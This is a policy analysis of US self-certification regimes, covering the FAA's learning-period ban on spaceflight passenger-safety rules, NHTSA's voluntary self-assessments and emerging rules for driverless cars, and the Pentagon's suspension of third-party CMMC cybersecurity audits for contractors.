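
In June 2004, SpaceShipOne became the first privately developed craft to carry a person into space. That December, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA authority over the safety of people on board commercial spacecraft but suspended most of that authority for eight years. The suspension, known as the learning period, was meant to let companies gain experience before the FAA wrote rules that might burden a new industry or lock in its designs too early.

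Spacecraft operators still need an FAA licence, but its main purpose is to protect people on the ground. Some of its conditions help passengers indirectly. GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2024) explains that operators must be able to detect smoke, put out a cabin fire and maintain breathable air, partly so that the crew can keep control of the vehicle. They must also show in a test flight that the vehicle's hardware and software work together before anyone else flies. FAA does not specify how, and it adapts the requirements to each vehicle. Blue Origin's New Shepard, for example, largely flies itself, so FAA decided that some crew training rules did not apply.

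In place of a safety certificate, passengers receive a written warning. The operator must tell them in plain language that:

- they could die or suffer serious injury or disability
- there are known hazards, which the operator has to describe, and unknown ones
- earlier spaceflights have had a certain number of deaths, serious injuries and catastrophic failures
- the operator's own type of vehicle has a certain safety record
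- the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people.

Passengers can ask questions and must consent in writing. They also sign agreements giving up most legal claims over the flight. FAA inspectors check that the briefing takes place by watching it or reviewing the company's records.

Private spaceflight relies on informed consent rather than self-certification. The space company discloses the danger, and the passenger accepts the risk. A light-sport manufacturer vouches for its aircraft, but a space company makes no statement of compliance about passenger safety, so it cannot be caught making a false one. FAA's *Human Space Flight* states that the agency "does not certify launch or reentry vehicles as safe for carrying humans".

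All seven operators that GAO interviewed described taking safety precautions of their own, and six provided or planned more training than FAA required. The operators said that safety was both an ethical duty and good business, since a fatal flight could damage the whole space tourism industry. But outsiders have little way to judge how good these precautions are. When researchers at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute, asked companies for their internal safety standards, the companies declined, citing trade secrets, security or other legal concerns.

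### Extensions to January 2028

Congress has moved the end of the learning period at least seven times.

| Date of the law | New end of the ban |
|---|---|
| December 2004 | 2012 (original date) |
| February 2012 | 1 October 2015 |
| November 2015 | 1 October 2023 |
| September 2023 | 1 January 2024 |
| December 2023 | 8 March 2024 |
| March 2024 | 11 May 2024 |
| May 2024 | 1 January 2025 |
| December 2024 | 1 January 2028 |

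SpaceNews attributes the early extensions to a lack of flights on which to base rules. That explanation was reasonable in 2012, when no commercial flight had carried people to space since SpaceShipOne's in 2004. The next was in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). The short extensions of 2023 and 2024 came while Congress was negotiating a longer law on the FAA's programmes. The expiry date moved from May 2024 to January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

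By then the shortage of flights was less severe. GAO counted one commercial launch or re-entry operation with people on board in 2020 and twelve in 2023. More licensed human flights took place between 2021 and May 2025 than in the previous 17 years, although the total was only 51.

Like a sunset clause, the ban has an end date, but its expiry would have changed little at first. The FAA could have proposed rules again but would not have had to, and companies could have kept flying on informed consent in the meantime. In 2023 the agency estimated that a final rule would take about five years from the first meeting of an industry committee advising on it. Each extension therefore delayed both the start of that process and the final rule.

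### Readiness indicators that nobody could measure

When Congress extended the ban in 2015, it also directed FAA to identify "key industry metrics" that might indicate readiness for a new safety framework. In 2017, FAA responded with three groups of indicators, covering the state of the industry, the industry's progress on its own safety framework, and the government's readiness.

The list of indicators included how much people were flying for adventure, how much evidence there was of unsafe operations, and how far industry had developed "a robust set" of consensus standards. FAA did not set a number or target for any of them. One indicator of the government's readiness was the status of the learning period itself. This made the test partly circular, because Congress was supposed to use the indicators to decide whether the learning period should end.

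*Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023), the independent review that Congress had ordered from RAND, found that many of the indicators were too poorly defined to support a valid assessment. Several interviewees thought the vagueness might be deliberate. FAA had written that the indicators were not pass/fail and gave Congress "maximum flexibility", and most of those involved had shown little interest in committing in advance to specific targets. As a result, both sides could reach opposite conclusions about the same industry without either being clearly wrong.

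In 2019, FAA told Congress that neither it nor the industry was ready. In 2023, it reported in *U.S. Department of Transportation Evaluation of Commercial Human Space Flight Activities* that both were, while acknowledging that its indicators lacked "specific and measurable metrics". The Commercial Space Transportation Advisory Committee (COMSTAC), which represented industry and other interests before the agency, objected to the draft in a 2023 reply with the same title. It pointed out that only three companies had flown people, that their vehicles were dissimilar and that flights were infrequent. It argued that informed consent should remain central until flights were routine, "which could take decades".

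### Slow standards and a short-staffed agency

The FAA and COMSTAC agreed that consensus standards mattered, and the 2015 law had required them to work on these together. ASTM formed a spaceflight committee in 2016. By October 2023 it had published one new standard specific to the safety of people on board, which covered how suborbital vehicles should tolerate failures. It published three more in October and November, on passengers' medical qualifications, the design of crewed suborbital vehicles, and survival on orbital vehicles.

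GAO called this progress slow. Counting more broadly, FAA found that ASTM and other bodies had published 35 standards between 2019 and 2021 that could apply to human spaceflight, though these were not necessarily written for that purpose. COMSTAC found that companies made minimal use of published standards, and FAA did not collect information on which ones they used.

The FAA's 2023 report gives several reasons for the delay. Engineers are scarce, and companies would rather have them work on vehicles than write standards. Committees also have no clear target for the standards without regulatory requirements. Companies were also unwilling to set up a shared system for reporting safety problems. They feared that reports would deter investors or help competitors, and they lacked the legal protection that airlines have when they share such data.

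Representatives of three operators put part of the blame on FAA, telling GAO that the agency had contributed little to ASTM's meetings. FAA acknowledged that it was short of staff, and the ban was one of the causes. The space office told GAO that it could not hire people for duties it had no legal authority to perform, including regulating the safety of people on board. In June 2023 it began recruiting for ten posts related to human spaceflight, and by February 2024 it had filled five. COMSTAC meanwhile cited FAA's limited resources as a reason for the agency not to take on more work. Supporters of the ban could therefore argue for keeping it by citing a staff shortage that it had helped to cause.

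Ligor and colleagues recommended letting the ban expire while giving FAA more resources and continuing to develop consensus standards. They found no evidence that the ban had helped produce standards, and could not rule out that the industry would have made the same progress without it. They also found no evidence that FAA would regulate hastily. FAA sponsored the study and had an interest in its findings, but Congress had required an independent review, and the researchers openly acknowledged how little data companies had let them see.

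### The industry committee's contrary view

In April 2023 the FAA chartered a rulemaking committee of companies, training providers, medical researchers and safety experts to advise on future rules. The committee reported in April 2025, after Congress had extended the ban to 2028. The committee found no "urgent need for a new safety framework", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026). It considered the industry still at an early stage and the existing arrangements appropriate.

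The committee also disputed the charge that standards were late. It suggested that their pace matched the industry's "minimal growth" and how much companies were still learning. It recommended a new list of readiness indicators and a permanent advisory committee. The FAA had no such committee after it terminated COMSTAC in 2025.

Companies that would have to obey new rules had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the risk of locking in one design is real when so few vehicles have flown. A senior SpaceX executive warned in 2023 that premature rules could freeze the industry at an early stage and slow the development of safer technology. FAA replies that it would write performance-based rules, which set a required result and let the company choose the design. That addresses the worry about freezing designs, but FAA would still have to decide what level of performance to require, with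 little flight experience to guide it.

As of November 2026, no tourist or government astronaut had died on a US commercial spaceflight, but 51 flights are far too few to show that the risk is low. One of the 36 suborbital flights among them ended in a fatal crash, a failure rate of nearly 3%.

### What FAA may do after a serious accident

The ban has an exception for accidents and near misses. FAA may restrict or prohibit a design feature or operating practice that has caused a serious or fatal injury to someone on board, or that contributed to an unplanned event with a high risk of such an injury. FAA must describe the event that justifies the rule.

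The exception has applied once. In October 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke apart on a test flight after the co-pilot unlocked its movable tail too early. One pilot died and the other was injured. The FAA could have issued a rule in response but was not required to, and so far it has not. The NTSB, which led the investigation, did not recommend new regulations.

An accident involving paying passengers might have a different effect. Congress could remove the ban at any time, and it has changed FAA's duties after a disaster before. In 1996, after a high-profile airline accident, it ended the agency's duty to promote aviation and left it to regulate. FAA must still both promote and regulate commercial spaceflight. Some who want gradual rulemaking to start now argue that rules written after a fatal flight would be rushed and worse. Industry representatives also fear rushed rules, but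 most have concluded that companies should keep avoiding accidents, not that FAA should start earlier.

### Why the standards came at different speeds

Market size is one explanation. By early 2010 manufacturers had produced about 1,300 light-sport aircraft under the ASTM standards, according to the FAA. AVweb had earlier reported about 3,000, perhaps because it counted a wider range of aircraft. Dozens of firms could share the work of writing standards, and each could use them on every aircraft it sold. By contrast, three companies were flying people to space in 2023, and one official told the RAND researchers that a "large segment of the industry is just trying to survive".

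An external standard can work even in a small market if a powerful customer insists on one. NASA buys seats for its astronauts on commercial spacecraft and requires a design's calculated risk of losing the crew to be no more than 1 in 270. It can also demand to see the engineering data, whereas tourists can only refuse to buy. SpaceX had to meet NASA's safety standards to win its business, and then generally relied on those standards when applying to the FAA for licences to carry private passengers.

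The variety of designs is a second possibility. The 2004 limits kept light-sport aeroplanes similar to one another, and engineers had been building small aeroplanes for a century. Spacecraft have much less in common. New Shepard is a capsule launched vertically on a rocket, SpaceShipTwo was a piloted winged craft released from a larger aircraft, and SpaceX's Dragon goes into orbit. One set of detailed requirements would not fit all three.

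ASTM has dealt with variety in aviation, however, by writing separate standards for different classes of aircraft. Its standard for powered-lift aircraft and multicopters was ready for the July 2026 changeover, even though these are new types with little service history. Several interviewees in the RAND study thought space companies could agree on broad standards that set out basic principles. Variety makes detailed agreement harder, but it does not explain why there was so little agreement on the basics.

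The legal default probably matters more. Without an accepted ASTM standard, a light-sport manufacturer could not declare compliance and get a certificate by that route. It would have had to pay for type certification or sell kits. Every month of delay meant lost sales, so the firms on the committee had a strong reason to finish. Space companies could sell tickets whether or not a standard existed. Finishing the standards would also have weakened one of their main arguments for extending the ban, which was that regulation should wait until the standards were ready. These incentives could slow the work even if no company obstructed it, because companies could give their engineers more urgent tasks.

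The timing of the spaceflight standards fits this explanation. Three of the first four appeared in October and November 2023, just after the date when the ban had long been due to expire and while the FAA was openly preparing to regulate. The drafts must have been under way for some time, so the timing may be a coincidence. The two cases also differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, and light-sport manufacturers would probably have moved faster than space companies under any default. But the default is the one difference that Congress could have changed. It could, for example, have let the ban lapse automatically unless companies had adopted a minimum set of standards by a fixed date.

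No such condition applies to the January 2028 deadline. The law that set it did not require further FAA reports on the progress of standards. If the ban lapses, companies can keep flying passengers on informed consent while FAA spends several years writing a rule. If Congress extends the ban again, they can do so for longer.

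## Self-driving vehicles: voluntary safety self-assessments since 2016

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, but those standards do not cover software that drives a car without a human. In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, responded by asking developers to voluntarily assess their own systems and report the results. Ten years later the assessments are still voluntary, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, and NHTSA has only just begun work on a performance standard.

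### Certification since 1966

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the government sets performance requirements, such as the distance within which a car must stop, and has to state them in objective terms. The manufacturer decides how to establish that a model meets them, then attaches a label certifying that it does. The government does not approve cars before they go on sale. NHTSA buys and tests a sample of new vehicles, and manufacturers must recall cars that do not comply. The agency can also order a recall for a safety defect that no standard covers.

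Carmakers have less freedom under this system than food companies that decide for themselves whether an ingredient is safe, because NHTSA can use an objective test to prove a certification false. But the standards cover equipment and crash protection, and they assume a human driver. The states test and license human drivers. A self-driving car with an ordinary steering wheel, pedals and mirrors can therefore meet every federal standard however badly its software drives.

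NHTSA drew this distinction in June 2026, when it proposed changes to the brake standard. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that whether a vehicle brakes appropriately in a given driving situation is "an independent question." NHTSA can order a recall of defective driving software, but it first needs evidence of a defect, which often comes from crashes. Some states, notably California, require permits for driverless cars, while others require very little.

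### From a 15-point letter to a 12-part brochure

NHTSA first tried to fill the gap with the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016. The agency asked companies to send it a safety assessment letter covering 15 areas, including cybersecurity, crash protection, privacy and ethics. For each area, the company would state whether it met the guidance, did not meet it or considered it inapplicable. NHTSA wanted the letter at least four months before a company began testing on public roads. The letter was voluntary, but NHTSA said it might later make it mandatory by rule.

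A year later, under a new administration, NHTSA replaced the letter with a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment. This has 12 elements:

- the company's overall approach to system safety
- the roads, weather and other conditions the system is designed for, known as its operational design domain
- how it detects and responds to objects and events
- how it reaches a safe state when something fails
- how the company validates the system
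- how the vehicle communicates with people inside and outside it
- cybersecurity
- protection of occupants in a crash
- what the vehicle does after a crash
- data recording
- consumer education and training
- compliance with federal, state and local law.

The new guidance dropped privacy, ethics, and registration and certification from the list, and removed the four-month wait. It encouraged companies to publish their assessments instead of sending NHTSA a letter, and stated that the agency had no mechanism to compel them to do so. A company could address all 12 remaining elements by describing its procedures, without giving any test results.

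Only 16 companies had published a self-assessment by November 2019, according to the accident investigators at the NTSB, although the Department of Transportation had estimated earlier that year that more than 80 were testing automated vehicles. NTSB staff found that some assessments were detailed and others read like marketing brochures. More companies have published since, but they still choose what to include. The assessments are too uneven for readers to use them to compare developers. A thin assessment does not prove that a vehicle is dangerous, because a company with a good safety programme may prefer not to describe it.

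In 2017, nearly all the automated cars on American roads were test vehicles with a human ready to take over. The same 12 elements of the guidance now apply to commercial fleets with nobody at the wheel.

### The death in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and each time it discarded her previous path and predicted a new one. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. It relied on a human operator to intervene, but the operator was watching a video on her phone.

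Uber published its first safety self-assessment in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash. In its final report a year later, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require every company testing on public roads to submit an assessment, which had been voluntary, and that NHTSA itself evaluate whether each company's plans included adequate safeguards. NHTSA did not adopt either recommendation.

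It is uncertain whether a mandatory assessment would have saved Herzberg. The NTSB found that Uber's automated driving unit had no formal safety plan at the time. A reviewer asking about system safety might well have noticed this, but would have needed the knowledge to judge Uber's answers and the power to stop the tests.

### Mandatory crash reports

NHTSA's first binding requirement specific to automated driving was its Standing General Order of June 2021. The order requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance systems, which leave a human responsible for driving. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) acknowledges that the agency had previously learned of such crashes haphazardly, from the press, local police or companies that chose to report them.

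The order is another case of layering because it adds a reporting duty to a voluntary regime. It has also led to enforcement. In May 2026, for example, NHTSA began investigating the company Avride after reviewing its crash reports and video from several incidents in Texas. The agency questioned how competently the system changes lanes and responds to vehicles or stationary objects ahead.

NHTSA narrowed the order in 2025, so that companies no longer had to report some kinds of crashes that had seldom led to follow-up, file duplicate reports, or file monthly reports when they had no crashes. Between June and the end of that year, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving and 787 involving driver assistance. NHTSA says its contacts with companies under the revised order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. The investigations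 and recalls show that the agency uses the reports, but the reports do not provide a crash rate because the order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles have driven.

The Cruise case showed that companies do not always report honestly. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month, saying among other things that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

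NHTSA could penalize a company for an incomplete crash report because it had ordered companies to file one, and California could suspend the service because it had issued a permit. The self-assessments were voluntary, so a company that left out an embarrassing fact would not have broken any comparable duty to NHTSA.

### AV STEP, a voluntary successor

NHTSA's acting administrator, Ann Carlson, announced a replacement in July 2023. CBT News reported that she expected to publish a formal proposal that autumn. NHTSA published the proposal, *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), or AV STEP, in January 2025, five days before a change of president.

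The programme would have introduced third-party assessment, but only for companies that chose to join. They would have had to obtain independent assessments of their safety management and their safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They would also have given NHTSA information about their vehicles and operations, and accepted its oversight. In return, they could have sought permission for vehicles that did not meet the existing standards.

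The new administration did not pursue the proposal, and NHTSA withdrew it on 26 June 2026. According to Covington, the agency cited industry comments suggesting that few companies would take part, and safety advocates' concern that a voluntary programme would not be comprehensive enough. Both criticisms are reasonable, but they apply at least as strongly to the self-assessments that the withdrawal left in place.

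### Removing old design rules

Much of NHTSA's recent work on automated vehicles consists of removing obstacles in existing standards, some of which require equipment that a car without a human driver does not need. In 2026 the agency proposed to exempt vehicles without manual controls from the requirements for a gear-position display, windscreen wipers and defrosters. It also proposed to drop the requirement that these vehicles have a hand- or foot-operated brake control, but to keep the same stopping distances. In October it proposed further equipment rules, including specifications for cyan lights on automated vehicles (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*).

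These changes are reasonable in themselves, since a brake pedal does nothing for safety in a car that no human can drive. But none of them specifies how well the software must drive, which would require a new performance rule.

The old design rules have also had the useful side effect of giving NHTSA a chance to examine some vehicles and impose conditions before commercial service begins, because a company whose vehicle does not comply has to ask the agency for an exemption. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards because its vehicle has no manual controls. To grant such an exemption, NHTSA generally has to find that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies and that the exemption is in the public interest. The application drew over a hundred comments. Many disability and industry groups supported Zoox,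 while organized labour was critical.

NHTSA approved the exemption in July 2026. It allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, under conditions the agency can change as the technology develops, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Zoox could previously operate its vehicles on public roads under a demonstration exemption but could not charge for rides.

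Tesla certified that its Cybercab, which also lacks a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, met all applicable standards, and put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine the data behind the certification and how far it depended on Tesla's judgement that certain standards did not apply to the car. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the existing standards remain in force until NHTSA finishes revising them. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, contrasts Tesla's self-certification with Zoox's decision to ask for permission first.

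The difference will matter less if NHTSA completes its revisions. NHTSA expects that exemptions for individual vehicles may then be unnecessary, so a company in Zoox's position could certify its own vehicle and start service without agreeing to any federal conditions. Exemptions were always an odd way to supervise automated driving, because a vehicle needs one only if it lacks required equipment, and a robotaxi with a steering wheel can operate without one. Still, removing the design rules before a performance rule is ready would reduce federal review in the meantime.

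### Writing new performance rules

NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it was starting work on performance requirements for automated driving. It plans to identify "behavioral competencies", the things a system must be able to do in traffic, and a test for each. According to the rule's entry in the federal regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, there is not yet a uniform way to assess self-driving vehicles. The entry schedules the first step, a request for public comment, for October 2026 and lists no legal deadline for the rule.

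Recent incidents suggest what the competencies might include. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026). Its cars have also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, has told developers to keep their vehicles out of the way of emergency crews. He said officials aimed to finish the new requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

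That schedule is ambitious. NHTSA (2026), a report to Congress, describes continuing research into basic questions such as how to select test scenarios, how far to rely on simulation, and how to record a vehicle's real-world performance independently of its maker. In July the agency announced a three-year, $5 million consortium called A2SCEND, run with an affiliate of the engineering society SAE International, to gather data for the standards. If it runs the full three years, it will still be at work when the rule it is meant to inform is due.

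NHTSA is also updating its technical guidance. It calls this the first update since 2017, although it issued a supplement in 2020. The update will cover safety management, remote assistance, behaviour after a crash and encounters with emergency responders. It will probably be ready well before any standard, but companies won't have to follow it.

### The safety case in the SELF DRIVE Act

The first SELF DRIVE Act, which the House of Representatives passed in 2017, would have made safety assessments compulsory. Until NHTSA finished a rule on the subject, companies would have had to send the agency the assessment letters it had requested in 2016. The Senate never passed a companion bill.

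As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in February, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* would prohibit the sale of an automated vehicle unless its manufacturer had prepared a safety case. The safety case would have to support the conclusion that the system would not present "an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". It would also have to explain how the vehicle detects pedestrians and other road users, obeys traffic law, recognizes the limits of its operating conditions and, if fully driverless, comes to a safe stop. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to issue a standard requiring safety cases, and would have to explain any delay to Congress.

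The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), a revised version from the same month, changed the test to whether the system "meets the need for motor vehicle safety". It also made it optional for the safety case to describe how the manufacturer manages safety and monitors vehicles in service. The bill would set up a national crash database and require quarterly reports of miles driven, which would make it possible to calculate crash rates.

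Both versions would make a voluntary publication a legal duty but leave most of the judgement to the manufacturer. Congress and NHTSA would decide what the safety case had to discuss. The manufacturer would choose the criteria for acceptable performance, assess its own system against them and give NHTSA the document only if asked. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected at a House hearing that an earlier draft would not require companies to submit safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. His objection applies equally to the February texts. Submission on request lets NHTSA concentrate on companies that worry it, but the agency may not know which companies should worry it until something goes wrong.

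A House subcommittee advanced the bill on 10 February. It would also override state laws on automated vehicles and allow cars without manual controls. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) describes support from an industry group representing Waymo and carmakers, and resistance from unions. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the full committee had not reached bipartisan agreement by June. A separate bill on automated trucks had by then cleared another House committee by 62 votes to 2. The truck bill would require a safety case showing that a truck performs at least as safely as one driven by a human, which is a more specific test than either version of the SELF DRIVE Act contains.

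### Would an early standard freeze bad designs?

Space companies make a similar argument for keeping their learning period. For cars, NHTSA itself made the argument in December 2020, when it asked for comments on a possible safety framework. It warned that a premature standard could measure the wrong thing, constrain designs unnecessarily and divert engineers from safety work to passing a test. The existing standards show that the danger is real. Regulators reasonably assumed when writing them that every car had a driver, and decades later companies need exemptions for vehicles that lack equipment for one.

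One reply is that the problem came from prescribing equipment. A rule that vehicles must stop for a school bus with flashing lights does not specify a sensor or software, so it would still make sense if the technology changed completely. NHTSA is already taking this approach with brakes by keeping the stopping-distance requirement and dropping the requirement for a pedal.

But a performance rule for driving is harder to write than one for braking. The law requires objective tests, and Morrison says a manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. To make the school bus rule objective, NHTSA would have to specify the position of the bus, the approach speed, the weather and many other conditions. Developers could then tune their software to those conditions, and a car that passed might still fail on a wet road with a different bus. A large and varied set of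 tests would reduce this problem but would not eliminate it.

A safety case is more flexible because each manufacturer can argue from its own design, but experts can disagree about whether the argument succeeds. The SELF DRIVE Act is meant to reconcile flexibility with objectivity by authorizing NHTSA to set "objective content requirements" for safety cases. The agency could then easily prove that a required chapter was missing, but it would be much harder to prove that a chapter was wrong.

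The worry about freezing designs therefore justifies caution about detailed driving tests. But it is a poor reason to keep the assessments voluntary, since requiring companies to submit evidence to NHTSA does not lock them into a design. The NTSB's 2019 recommendation would have imposed this requirement without waiting for a performance standard.

### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that harmonizes vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They rely on a safety case instead of a single numerical threshold, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles in service. The revised SELF DRIVE Act would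 leave these elements optional in the safety case.

The forum adopted two texts because countries certify cars differently. One is a UN Regulation for countries, including those of the European Union, where a public authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries that use self-certification can also adopt. Autonomous Vehicle International expected the new rules to take effect about a month after the vote. That seems too early for the UN Regulation, since governments normally have six months to object to a new one.

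The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation, but the regulation has no force in American law unless NHTSA adopts it through a rulemaking. That could be difficult because a US standard must be objective enough for a manufacturer to certify its own compliance. According to a UN session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

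## Cybersecurity of US government suppliers: self-attestation and the suspended audits

A government buyer can put new demands in a contract, whereas a regulator such as NHTSA has to write a rule before it can demand anything new from an industry. Federal purchasing should therefore be one of the easier places to replace self-attestation with outside checks, but the US government has retreated from such checks twice. In June 2025 it cancelled a plan to verify what software companies said about their security, and in January 2026 it stopped requiring agencies to collect those statements. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended independent audits of defence contractors, four months before they were due to become standard.

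### The 110 controls and the self-reported score

Defence contractors hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified information, such as the drawings for an aircraft part. The government calls this controlled unclassified information. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle it have had to follow SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The version in force contains 110 requirements, usually called controls, covering areas such as staff training, two-factor authentication and monitoring for risks. The government therefore had an external standard from the beginning, but mostly relied on contractors to say whether they met it.

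From November 2020, contractors had to score their compliance and post the result in a Pentagon database. A company starts with 110 points and deducts five, three or one for each control it lacks, depending on how much harm the gap could do. A few controls earn partial credit. For example, a machine shop with no two-factor authentication loses five points, but one that uses it only for administrators and people logging in remotely loses three. The possible deductions add up to 313, so the lowest score is −203.

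Contractors did not have to reach a minimum score, and one with a poor score could generally keep working as long as it had a written plan for closing the gaps. *Summit 7's A CMMC Pause Deep‑Dive Review with Brett Cox*, a podcast from a company that sells compliance services, calls this the "post any score" era.

The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation of the NIST standard, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. *Rulemaking by Memo* (McLaughlin and Rishikof, 2026) cites industry assessments in which no company was fully compliant. These findings show that the Pentagon could not rely on a claim of full compliance without checking it. They do not show how insecure the typical contractor was, because the samples are small and a company that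 lacks even one of the 110 controls counts as non-compliant.

### MORSECORP: a score of 104 that was really −142

MORSECORP, an Army and Air Force contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021, which meant it was missing six points' worth of controls. In July 2022 a cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was actually −142, which meant it was missing 252 points' worth.

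Deterioration over the eighteen months between the two scores is unlikely to explain the gap. In its settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that it had not fully implemented the controls at any time between January 2018 and February 2023. It also admitted that it had no consolidated written security plan for its systems until January 2021, and that it had used an outside company to host its email without ensuring that the host met the required security standard.

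MORSECORP left its score of 104 in the Pentagon's database for another eleven months. It corrected the score in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which $851,000 went to the whistleblower who had brought the case.

The outside assessment of MORSECORP was evidently competent, but the consultant reported to the company, which had no immediate reason to pass on the bad news. An outside assessment protects a buyer only if the buyer sees the result or the supplier must pass to win work.

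### CMMC, the planned successor

The Pentagon designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to provide that kind of check. It announced the programme in 2019 and published the first version in January 2020, with five levels and an outside assessment for every contractor. Companies complained about the cost and complexity. GAO recommended that the Pentagon communicate better with industry, plan how to evaluate its pilot and measure whether the programme achieved results. The Pentagon agreed and said it would address them in a revised version, CMMC 2.0, which it finalized in 2024. The revision reduced the levels to three and let more companies assess themselves.

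| Level | Who needs it | Requirements | Planned check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors with basic, non-public contract information | 15 basic safeguards | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | Contractors with controlled unclassified information | The 110 NIST controls | Accredited assessor every three years, or self-assessment for less sensitive work |
| 3 | Contractors on high-priority programmes facing sophisticated attackers | The 110 controls and additional ones | Government assessors |

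Contractors pay private companies, accredited by a body called the Cyber AB, to carry out Level 2 assessments. The assessors examine a contractor's policies and technical records, interview its employees and test selected security measures.

An acquisition rule that took effect on 10 November 2025 added the requirements to contracts (Federal Register, 2025). Phase I began that day and allowed contractors to meet the new requirements by assessing themselves. Phase II, due on 10 November 2026, would have made an accredited assessment a condition of winning many contracts that involve controlled unclassified information. Government assessments at Level 3 were to follow in November 2027, and CMMC was to cover all relevant contracts from November 2028.

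### The suspension of 13 July 2026

The Pentagon suspended Phase II on 13 July 2026 in memoranda signed by its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and its acquisition chief, Michael Duffey. New contracts could require self-assessments but not outside assessments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), officials also had to remove requirements for outside assessments from open solicitations "as soon as practicable" and from existing contracts before the next option or at the next routine modification.

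The two officials gave their reasons in the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). Davies said CMMC created "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, and that there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline. Duffey said the suspension would stop the programme from forcing companies out of the defence industry.

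The cost figures came from the Small Business Administration (SBA), another federal agency. MeriTalk reports that the SBA estimated a cost of $593,800 for a small business that needs a third-party assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) puts the total cost to small businesses at more than $7 billion.

Most of that money does not go to assessors. McLaughlin and Rishikof point out that the $388,600 largely pays for security measures that the government has required of contractors for years and still requires. On the SBA's figures, the suspension saves a small firm about $205,000, or roughly a third of the total. The comparison is rough because the two estimates describe different kinds of firm. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's estimate for a small company's first assessment was lower, at about $102,000.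 The assessor's fee was $31,000 of this, and the rest was for the company's time and paperwork.

The Pentagon asked industry for comments on CMMC when it announced the suspension, and the replies also suggest that the audit was a minor part of the burden. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* summarizes Federal News Network's reporting on internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also mentioned the cost of assessments.

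However, an audit can be expensive for a firm even if the assessor's fee is small. A company that has put off buying encryption for five years can keep putting it off under self-assessment, but has to buy it before an assessor comes. That expense is a cost of CMMC to the firm, although the programme was meant to make firms pay it.

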